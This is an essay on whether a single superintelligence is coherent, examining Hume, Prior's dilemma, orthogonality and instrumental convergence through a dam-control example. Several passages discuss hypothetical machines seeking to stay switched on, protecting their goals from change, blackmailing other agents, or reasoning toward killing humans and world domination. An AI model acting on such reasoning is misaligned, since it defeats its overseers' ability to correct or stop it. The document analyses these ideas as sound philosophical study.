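# Whether a single superintelligence is possible if its goals come from outside and its knowledge is limited

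## What is claimed and what is disputed

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually a machine, that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone could build one, how it would come about and what it would do. Some critics hold that the idea makes no sense in its strongest form, a single all-powerful mind that improves itself without limit. They argue that facts alone supply no goals, so such a mind's goals must come from outside its knowledge, and that any physical system can know only part of the world that contains it.

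That grand version raises four separate questions: whether such a mind would know everything, whether it could do everything, whether there would be only one, and whether it could arise by rapid self-improvement. A critic can be right about the first and wrong about the other three.

### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singleton

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a critique of that book, quotes his definition of a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition measures the system against human performance and does not require it to know or do everything.

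Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work sympathetic to Bostrom's concerns, gives a more explicit definition. It requires a system to beat all humans by a wide margin in every cognitive domain, or at least to perform as well as possible where no such margin exists, as in noughts and crosses, where a careful player cannot be beaten. The entry says that superintelligences have limits but could still be very powerful, just as a supernova is very hot without being infinitely hot. Such a system could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but no human could say whether its estimate was likely to be too high or too low. Similarly, if a person can see that one course of action has a better expected outcome for the system's goals than another, the system very probably will not choose the worse one. It may not choose the better one either, since it may have found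 a third that is better than both.

The intelligence explosion is an older idea. Good (1962), a statistician, imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then paying many times more for one with that of a baby. He imagined educating the second machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He returned to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces the passage in which Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. He argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

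Good's steps lead to a better machine, but they do not establish that each gain speeds up the next, which is what separates an explosion from ordinary progress. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument more cautiously. The summary *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis”* gives his version as follows: if there is AI at the human level, there will soon be AI above it, and soon after that AI far above it, "absent defeaters", meaning catastrophes such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike. This version still depends on the claim that each advance would come soon after the last.

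Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that enforces itself once enough people follow it. A singleton can contain a great variety of agents with different goals, and several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. The number of minds can therefore differ from the number of highest authorities. Minds can also be hard to count. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes a "collective" superintelligence that consists of many smaller intellects working together.

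### Three strengths of "all-powerful"

"All-powerful" can mean able to do anything logically possible, that is, anything that can be described without contradiction. It can also mean able to do anything the laws of physics allow or, far more modestly, able to overcome all human opposition.

The logical sense of "possible" is the one used in theology. Barta (2023), in the unpublished draft *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, starts from the God of classical theism, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good. Because a machine exists in a finite world, Barta replaces "all" with "optimally", meaning as powerful, as knowledgeable and as good as physics permits. He argues that nothing could have all three properties. Designs with several aims tend to reach a point where doing better on one means doing worse on another, and Barta thinks we should presume such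 a trade-off between goodness and either capability or knowledge until someone proves otherwise. In one of his scenarios, a machine probes ever smaller particles at ever higher energies until an experiment destroys it.

Barta's argument establishes only a presumption, and the conflict he describes always has goodness on one side. If the machine need not be perfectly good, his argument does not rule out a very powerful one, which is the kind people worry about.

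Most of the literature on AI risk is about the modest sense. Bostrom's example of a machine singleton is one so powerful that "no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans", which covers rival machines as well as people. In his 2014 book he writes of a "decisive strategic advantage", which Benthall reports as enough technological advantage "to achieve complete world domination". A system could have that advantage and still be unable to do most of what physics allows.

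In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every item in it, and that is vast enough to analyse all these data. For this intellect, now called Laplace's demon and used as an emblem of total knowledge, "nothing would be uncertain". *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) points out that Laplace attached little importance to the demon. Within two pages he explained that a molecule of vapour moves as regularly as a planet and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. His remedy for that ignorance was probability. The essay splits the demon's task into laws, data and computation, and leaves open whether a proof that any of these resists shortcuts would rule out demon-like intelligences.

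### The sceptical argument, reconstructed

Critics have mostly defended the point about goals and the point about knowledge in separate literatures. No standard text seems to combine the two and draw all the conclusions discussed here, so the following argument is a reconstruction.

1. **The goals premise.** Knowledge does not yield final goals. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and it reaches the system from elsewhere: from a designer, from training or from evolution.
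2. **The knowledge premise.** A physical system has finite memory, finite computation and finite contact with the world, so it knows only part of its environment.
3. Therefore no system is omnipotent.
4. Therefore no system can drive an intelligence explosion from within.
5. Therefore there cannot be just one superintelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to making the whole argument, in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He says that people who fear a machine takeover commit two fallacies. They confuse intelligence with motivation, although "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". They also assume that intelligence can solve any problem, although a real knower, unlike Laplace's demon, has to learn about the world "one domain at a time". Pinker uses these points to dismiss godlike machines and runaway self-improvement,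 but he does not argue that there must be more than one superintelligence.

*Naturalizing relevance realization*, a 2024 article on cognition, argues that living things set their own intrinsic goals and that no algorithm can fully capture how they pick out what matters to them. This sharpens the contrast between organisms and machines whose goals come from outside, but the article is not about the number of superintelligences.

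Oddly, the people the reconstructed argument targets accept both of its premises, or something close to them, so the dispute is about what follows from them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He notes that the thesis can draw support from David Hume's view that belief alone does not move anyone to act. Bostrom sees the thesis as a reason to worry, because it means great intelligence would not guarantee decent aims. Arbital states outright that a superintelligence's knowledge would be limited.

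**No omnipotence.** If omnipotence means being able to do anything logically possible, the conclusion that the system lacks it hardly needs the argument, since a machine that obeys the laws of physics cannot outrun light, however much it knows. If it means being able to do anything physically possible, the argument also needs the premise that at least one physically possible feat depends on information the system cannot get. This is plausible enough. A machine in front of a combination lock could physically enter the right digits at the first attempt, but it cannot do so reliably without some way to learn them. Chaotic systems offer larger-scale examples, because tiny differences at the start grow until they make the forecast useless. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* observes that one can often still predict the statistics of such a system, and that a superintelligence might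 do this better than we can, but that in some kinds of chaos the statistics themselves shift unpredictably.

The two premises, that the machine's goals come from outside and that its knowledge is limited, do not show that it would lose to human opponents. To deny that it could be omnipotent in the modest sense, a critic would also have to show that the gaps in its knowledge fall where those opponents could exploit them. Humans have gaps too, and a superintelligence by definition outperforms them in nearly every domain.

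**No explosion from within.** Here Benthall gives the most careful support. He takes over Bostrom's simple model, in which intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / R

The term aI is the system's own effort and b is everyone else's. If R is constant, I grows exponentially. If R rises linearly with I, as cI + d, the rate at which I grows approaches the constant a/c and there is no explosion. So the extra premise is that improvement gets harder at least about as fast as the system gets better at it.

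Benthall treats prediction as part of intelligence and asks what a system could improve about its predictions by altering only itself. Its calculations cannot improve beyond perfect accuracy, and its hardware limits its speed. It cannot improve its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data, by reasoning alone. The remaining way to improve is to get better data, which has to come from outside. He concludes that self-modification alone will not produce a superintelligence, but says that the case is not decisive.

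The argument from limited knowledge works well against a mind cut off from the outside world. But the machine Good described in 1962 was designing a *larger* machine, so his idea involved new hardware from the beginning. A system that orders chips and runs experiments is drawing on the outside world, and each gain might still speed up the next. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who argues that this would be slow because a machine that designs a better processor in an instant must still wait for factories, energy and materials from around the world. Such delays make a sudden intelligence explosion less likely. The premise that knowledge is limited isn't enough to determine whether the resources needed for each gain would rise steeply enough to prevent a slower one.

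An agent with almost any final goal has an instrumental reason to become more capable, because greater capability helps it achieve that goal. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. It holds whether the goal came from a programmer or from anywhere else, so the critic's premise that the goals come from outside does not show that the agent would lack a reason to become more capable.

Of the critic's conclusions, the claim that there cannot be just one superintelligence goes furthest beyond the two premises. If goals come from outside, different makers can install different goals, but they can also install the same goal in a million systems, so the critic must also assume that rival goals persist. If every party has blind spots, these need not balance out, so the critic must also assume that no party can win. Even both assumptions together may not rule out a singleton in Bostrom's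 sense, since rivals who cannot beat each other might still negotiate a common authority. *God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in Palladium magazine, claims that a stable singleton is impossible, but that claim needs support beyond the two premises.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Writers on both sides use "impossible" in quite different senses. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, specify theirs. They distinguish between what today's technology cannot do, what the laws of physics forbid, and what mathematics rules out, and their own claim is mathematical. They argue that matching human intelligence would require software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, which would in turn require a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves. They hold that no such model of a complex system is possible, and conclude that no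 machine will ever match human intelligence or set off an intelligence explosion. The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps the core argument.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the argument shows only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one. The argument's first step looks weaker still, because a machine might do what people do without copying how they do it, as aeroplanes fly without flapping.

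Evidence from what AI systems currently do becomes outdated. Pinker wrote in 2018 that he knew of no project to build a general artificial intelligence. Five years later, Palladium named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies trying to make the arrival of such a system go well.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it is open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Incoherence: the description contradicts itself | A weaker description may escape, as when "able to do everything" becomes "able to prevail over people" |
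| Theorem | Incoherence, for anything that fits the theorem's assumptions | Real systems may not fit them, which is the trouble with Landgrebe and Smith's emulation step |
| Physical calculation | Physical impossibility: a ceiling on speed, memory or measurement | The ceiling may lie far above human performance |
| Growth model | Improbability of an explosion, given assumed rates | Other rates give other results, as in Benthall's two cases |
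| Observation of AI systems | Present absence of an ability or a tendency | Later systems may have it |

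## Hume's argument that facts do not supply goals

The premise that knowledge does not yield final goals goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He made two relevant claims in different parts of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740). People usually cite only the is-ought gap, but the less famous claim has more to do with machines.

### Two claims in the *Treatise*

Hume ends *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* with a paragraph remarking that every moral writer he has read starts by stating what is the case, about God or human affairs, and then moves without notice to what ought to be. He writes that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer must explain how it can be deduced from statements of an entirely different kind. In the personal essay *Hume Was Right*, Elias Kunnas reads this as a demand for an explanation rather than a ban, which fits the wording. Later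 philosophers turned the passage into a thesis they call Hume's Law, which says that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be.

The other claim, which Hume argues for in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, is that reason alone never makes anyone act. Some reasoning compares ideas, as arithmetic does, but a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Other reasoning traces causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another does not move us if we care about neither. Reasoning can redirect or end a desire, as when someone who longs for a fruit learns that it tastes bad, but it cannot create one from nothing. Hume thinks a desire does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false and no fact can contradict it. He therefore accepts that a man who would let the whole world perish to spare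 his finger a scratch need not be making any mistake of reasoning.

Hume then applies his claim about motivation to morals. He argues that moral convictions move people to act and reason alone does not, so moral convictions do not come from reason alone.

Hume's Law concerns which sentences follow logically from others. Even if it were false, and a machine validly deduced from physics that it ought to relieve suffering, the machine would not act on that conclusion unless something in it turned such conclusions into action. Hume made this point himself: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He argues that anyone who believes in moral laws that bind every rational mind must also show that knowing those laws moves every such mind, however different the minds are in other ways. He thinks nobody could show that without experience of those minds.

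Hume's claim about motivation is therefore the one that bears on a machine's goals. It has to be adapted, because Hume was describing people and a machine need not have passions. In a machine, the counterpart of a passion is whatever part ranks the outcomes it predicts. An engineer could build a machine that does whatever it comes to believe it ought to do, but the engineer would then have supplied the ranking, so the goal would still come from outside.

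The logical claim still matters because, if the facts entailed a complete set of oughts, a perfectly informed mind could derive a single set of goals from them. A designer would then only have to connect the machine to the world.

### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior, who had defended Hume's Law in a book eleven years earlier, published what looked like a refutation of it. Charles Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book of that name by the philosopher Gillian Russell, gives a simplified version with two inferences:

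- Tea is popular in England. Therefore, either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Tea is not popular in England. Either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both are valid. "Either A or B" follows from A, whatever B is, and anyone who accepts "either A or B" and then rules out A has to accept B.

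Whether or not the either-or sentence is normative, one of the two inferences is a valid step from "is" to "ought". If the sentence is normative, the inference that ends with it draws a normative conclusion from a plain fact about tea. If it is not, the inference that starts from it draws a clearly normative conclusion from premises that are all non-normative.

Hume's Law should apply to the either-or sentence, because the sentence is equivalent to "if tea is not popular in England, every New Zealander ought to be shot", which is the kind of rule the law is supposed to stop anyone from deriving from facts. A defender might put the sentence in a third, mixed category, but then the law would not apply to it.

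Nobody could learn what to do from Prior's examples. Someone who accepts the either-or sentence only because tea is popular cannot then draw the inference that assumes tea is unpopular. Still, the examples show that Hume's law as usually worded is false, so a critic who wants to use it to prove that something is incoherent needs a version that is true.

### Repairing the logical claim

Pigden had offered a repair in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989). He treats Hume's Law as one case of the conservativeness of logic, the old idea that a valid argument's conclusion contains nothing that was not already in its premises. Prior's examples break that principle too, since New Zealanders appear in a conclusion but not in the premise. Pigden therefore amends it to allow a new term in a valid conclusion only if any other term of the same grammatical type could replace it and leave the argument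 valid. If "is a hedgehog" replaces "ought to be shot", the fact about tea still entails that either tea is popular or every New Zealander is a hedgehog.

On this account "ought" has no special status, because nobody can derive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs either. But the principle covers only non-logical words, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats "ought" as a logical word like "all" or "not". Pigden therefore has to deny that deontic logic is logic proper.

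Greg Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, noticed that examples like Prior's also threaten principles that hardly anyone doubts, such as the principle that no statement about the future follows from statements about the past. They proposed a single account of all such barriers between kinds of statement. Peter Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that "A is necessary" is descriptive and yet entails "A is obligatory". He also pointed out that their account puts Prior's either-or sentence in neither category, and so doesn't cover it.

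In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell later proved a theorem that deals with both complaints. Each of her models contains a set of possible worlds, one of them actual, and a record of what is true in each. At least one world counts as "superb", meaning that things there are as they ought to be. "It ought to be that p" is true when p holds in every superb world. A sentence is normative if changing only which worlds count as superb can turn it from true to false, and descriptive if no such change can. The theorem is that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true under every such change.

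To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then in some model the premises are true, and some change of superb worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so the change leaves them true. The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

Prior's inference from tea to the either-or sentence falls under the exception, because the fact about tea stays true whichever worlds are superb, and so does the whole sentence. His other inference has normative premises, because changing which worlds are superb can make the either-or sentence false. The exception also covers an example George Mavrodes published in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "p is impossible" entails "it is not the case that p ought to be". That holds whichever worlds are superb, because no world contains p.

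When the premises are descriptive, the exception applies in exactly the cases where the argument is valid, so the theorem forbids nothing that logic would otherwise allow. The theorem is useful as a test of which ought-claims stay true when we hold the facts fixed and vary the standard. Suppose the facts leave open one world where p holds and another where it does not. If the standard makes only the world without p superb, "p ought to be" is false, and if it makes only the world with p superb, "p ought not to be" is false. So the facts can rule out impossible options, but they entail neither claim about the options that remain.

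In *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy*, Graham Oddie thinks that Prior's examples leave the basic idea intact, but he offers a new argument that, in any adequate framework, a purely natural proposition entails a purely normative one. Even if he is right, the claim about motivation still stands, because a machine that deduced the normative proposition would still need something to make it act accordingly.

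### One complete model, two goals

A hypothetical machine controls a dam during a wet week and has only two possible actions. If it releases water, the main turbine produces 8 units of electricity and 2 salmon nests downstream survive. If it holds the water back, a small turbine produces 3 units and 9 nests survive. The machine's model of this world is complete and correct.

Economists and AI researchers often represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility:

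EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the machine takes action a, U(s) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Facts enter the formula through P. If U counts units of electricity, releasing scores 8 and holding scores 3. If U counts nests, releasing scores 2 and holding scores 9, so the same model leads to the opposite action. A further observation could only change P, which is already right. Telling the machine that the dam's owners love salmon would not help, because that is another fact about the world, and a machine that counts only electricity gives it no weight.

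If the machine compromises between electricity and nests, even complete measurements of the valley would not determine how much weight each ought to get. If electricity has a weight of w and nests have a weight of 1 − w, releasing the water scores 6w + 2 and holding it scores 9 − 6w, so the machine should release the water when w is above 7/12.

Facts can often resolve real disagreements more easily, because people want most things for the sake of something else. If the electricity mattered only because it kept a hospital open, news that the hospital had its own generator would settle the argument. In the example, electricity and salmon are final goals by stipulation.

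### Reading a goal off behaviour

One could try to fill in U by letting the machine watch people, work out what they want and adopt that. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, prove that watching people is not enough to work out what they want.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" treats an agent's complete behaviour, meaning what it would do in every situation, as the product of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. People often plan badly, so an observer cannot assume that the planner is perfect. But if the planner is unknown, every reward function fits the behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that would produce exactly that behaviour from it. For example, a dam keeper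 who releases water in a wet week may want electricity and choose well, or may want salmon and reliably choose the worst option.

A preference for the simplest explanation cannot be relied on to exclude absurd pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the pair, and they describe three absurd pairs that pass this test. In the first, a perfect planner maximises a reward for doing whatever the agent in fact does. In the second, the planner produces the behaviour with no reward at all. In the third, a planner that always does its worst is given the reverse of the first pair's reward. Each is about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, to within a fixed number of instructions. The true account of a person's wants and characteristic mistakes is probably longer. To get any further,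 the observer has to assume something about what counts as a mistake, and the behaviour does not supply that assumption.

The result extends Hume's point even to the goal "do what people want", whose details a machine might seem able to work out for itself. Someone has to give the machine both the goal and a way of interpreting it. The proof covers only behaviour. An observer who could also inspect the brain would know more, but would still have to decide which parts of the mechanism count as wanting and which as making mistakes. People read one another's wishes reasonably well, presumably because they already share many of the necessary assumptions.

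### The orthogonality thesis

If the facts do not determine U, a very capable machine might have almost any U, as the orthogonality thesis holds. The name comes from Bostrom's picture of intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill could serve a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to become unintelligent may not remain intelligent for long.

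The thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also work without anything that corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Stuart Armstrong gives the fullest defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that it is false if taken literally, and sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. This is trivially true of a machine with a separate utility function, because a programmer can replace the function and leave the planning unchanged, as in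 the dam example. Neural networks and people have no separable part of this kind, so he needs an argument that covers them as well.

Armstrong starts from AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives but that no real computer could run. He imagines giving a similar super-agent some goal G and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue G efficiently. If the super-agent can succeed, such a machine is possible. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for some G, the super-agent would fail, no training or evolution could produce the machine, and a strongly motivated human society could not build it even with huge resources and a million years of work. They must also hold that such a society could not achieve G itself, which Armstrong thinks goes against all we know about human nature.

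The thought experiment shifts the burden of proof to the doubter, who must name a goal and explain what would stop a capable system from pursuing it. For most goals, it is hard to think of anything that would. The thought experiment does not prove that the machine exists, since a doubter can answer that the super-agent would find no design. Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines that people could actually build, but do not prove it. Bostrom adds that installing a chosen goal may be difficult in practice. Finding out which goals current training methods produce requires measurement.

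### Whether a goal from outside is enough

The sceptical argument still has to show that a superintelligence is incoherent if its goals come from outside, and it is hard to see what would justify that step. To pursue a goal, a system needs the goal and some way of choosing actions that serve it. An expected-utility calculation gives the same result wherever the utility function came from. Hume himself describes benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children as instincts "originally implanted in our natures". If implanted goals made a mind incoherent, human minds would be incoherent too. A critic may answer that people can question the goals nature gave them, but whether a general intelligence would revise its goals is a separate dispute.

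One final goal is also enough to generate many others. Hume observed that when we desire something, we come to desire whatever we believe will bring it about. A machine can likewise derive further goals from a utility function and a model of causes. Suppose the dam machine must also handle dry weeks, when the water is too low for the main turbine and releasing water helps the salmon by keeping their nests covered.

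| | Release water | Hold water back |
|---|---|---|
| Wet week | 8 units of electricity, 2 nests | 3 units of electricity, 9 nests |
| Dry week | 0 units of electricity, 10 nests | 3 units of electricity, 4 nests |

Wet and dry weeks are equally likely, and the machine has to act before it knows which is coming. If its goal is electricity, its best policy without a forecast is always to release the water, which yields 4 units on average. With a reliable forecast, it could release in wet weeks and hold in dry ones, for an average of 5.5. If its goal is to save salmon nests, its best policy without a forecast is always to hold the water, which saves 6.5 nests on average. With a reliable forecast, it could save 9.5. The two goals require opposite actions in both wet and dry weeks, but either goal gives the machine a reason to seek the forecast. The machine would also gain from better sensors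 and from staying switched on, whichever goal it had.

This is a small example of instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument and listed self-improvement among the tendencies to expect in advanced AI systems. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that people do not have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most have good reason to do it. Similarly, a machine that places no final value on its own survival still has a reason to survive if its goal lies in the future and it can help achieve it. The same applies to self-improvement. Armstrong adds that power and the ability to cooperate with agents of similar ability would generally be in any agent's interest.

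Kunnas correctly points out that instrumental convergence describes what pursuing a goal requires, so it does not derive an "ought" from an "is". But he goes too far in treating persistence as a prerequisite for wanting anything, because a machine whose goal would be best served by its own destruction has no reason to persist. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them, and the reasons it describes can be outweighed. The electricity machine should give up to 1.5 units for a forecast but no more, and upgrading its own planning can likewise use more than it gains. A machine may also have a reason to improve itself but be unable to do so.

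Hume's claims undermine the idea that a perfect mind could find out what to do by learning everything. Knowledge does not determine one correct goal on which all intelligent systems must converge. Two superintelligences could share a complete and correct model of the world and still work against each other, as the two dam machines would.

### The moral realist's objection

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can object that the model leaves out moral facts. A mind that understood everything would understand these facts too, and if understanding them motivates it to act, sufficiently intelligent systems would converge on the same goals. Armstrong reports that versions of this view are surprisingly common. One builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must, to be consistent, respect the freedom and well-being of other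 agents.

Hume's Law does not refute moral realism. Pigden points out that facts fail to entail oughts for much the same reason that the past fails to entail the future, and nobody concludes from this that there are no truths about the future. So a realist can accept the dam example and still add a moral fact to the model, such as that it would be wrong to destroy the nests.

Bostrom replies that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully comprehends them is bound to be moved by them, a system could be superb at prediction and planning while lacking whatever faculty full comprehension requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, as Parfit thought, but he could still be an excellent planner. Armstrong makes a similar comparison with a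 cruise missile. We do not expect its trigger to block the detonation to save lives, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

This reply depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. A realist may object that moral understanding is a cognitive ability like any other, so a superintelligence would presumably have it. But a machine could predict moral judgments without being motivated by them. It might predict exactly what the wisest judge would say about the salmon and still go on generating electricity. The realist may be right that such a machine does not really understand morality, but it would still run the dam just as well.

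The realist's case for convergence requires that moral facts exist, and that every sufficiently capable system would discover them and be moved by them strongly enough to override whatever else it wants. This would be hard to establish for minds that do not yet exist. The objection also does not help the sceptic. If the realist is right, knowledge does yield final goals, and the sceptical argument's first premise is false. Superintelligences would then tend to share an aim, which would make it easier for them to act under a single authority.

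## Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goals

The machine at the dam acted on whichever utility function its makers gave it and never questioned it, but several philosophers doubt that a superintelligence would stay bound to a goal that someone else chose for it. They reason that it should be capable of any thinking that people can do, and people do question their goals. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, gives the example of someone who devotes years to a political cause and then leaves it for her family.

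### Why an agent would protect its goal

An agent is usually expected to keep its goal because it judges every option by its current goal, including the option of changing that goal. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it compares the two by how many paperclips would result, because making paperclips is still its goal while it deliberates. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

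The same reasoning applies to the dam. If the machine that counts electricity rewrote itself to count salmon nests, it would hold the water back in a wet week and lose 5 units by its present standard. Bostrom calls protecting one's present goal "goal-content integrity" and lists it among the instrumental goals that almost any agent would share.

Other considerations can outweigh this reason. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that can read the paperclip maker's code. It threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this argument holds under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision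 theory, a newer theory that its proponents designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

The reasoning also assumes that there is a definite goal to protect. Its defenders say that the activist who turned to her family never had a final goal, because evolution left people with a mix of instincts and social influences. They say that engineers can build machines in a more orderly way. Totschnig accepts that this explains some conversions, but he thinks others happen because people change their view of what is valuable.

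### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses one word in two senses. They reconstruct the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

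They think each premise is true if read charitably, but the two readings differ. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is the kind humans have, but more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow. It still doesn't follow if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, because the second premise then covers only part of what a superintelligence has.

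Müller and Cannon then read both premises using each sense of "intelligence". If both premises are about general intelligence, the second seems false to them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. Anyone who denies that a superintelligence could do the same must claim that it could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revision. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so Müller and Cannon want an argument for any of these claims.

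If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero are already superhuman at finding means to a goal, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A chess machine becomes dangerous when it can also reason about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare this ability to that of a general, who does more than a foot soldier looking for good ways to carry out his orders. The general keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that could widen its view that far would not also question whether its goal was worth pursuing.

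Müller and Cannon find the limits that others place on a superintelligence's reasoning arbitrary. Their example is a vastly improved AlphaGo. According to those who warn of AI risk, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it could not come to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

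Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is accessible to a machine in the weak sense if the machine can consider whether it is true, and in the strong sense if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, so every thought on the list is accessible to it in the weak sense. But greater intelligence makes some thoughts less accessible in the strong sense. A very intelligent machine will not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it is good at avoiding false beliefs.

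Whether the Go machine would conclude that keeping promises is better therefore depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false when everything else is equal, and the machine will see that. If it refers to some independent standard, such as the Ten Commandments or the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine may well agree that killing everyone scores badly, but it would still need a reason to care about that standard. Häggström concludes that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, but would rarely change it except in special cases like the ultimatum.

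Skill at finding means can extend to every domain, including ethics as a subject of study, so it is general enough for the first premise, which answers the charge of equivocation. Müller and Cannon's own example of a military general illustrates this. She gives up the battle because she is still trying to win the war. Taking a wider view helped her find better means to that end without changing it.

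The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine could not rise above its narrow outlook and switch to a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The answer would fail if the moral realist's case for convergence held in full. Häggström calls that case the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it.

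He also credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that there are possibilities in between. Suppose a system's goal moves over time through a space of possible goals. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere, while under the Tall Order it could settle in only one place. There might also be a moderate number of stable goals, in which case designers could choose among them but would have to start the system near a good one.

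### Whether a goal needs a justification

Totschnig thinks he has a decisive reason to expect a general intelligence to change its goal. Such a system would understand what goals are, including that a goal gets its authority from a value it is meant to serve. It would therefore regard a goal with no such basis as void, and would adopt only goals that the values it recognised could support. He holds that this follows whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

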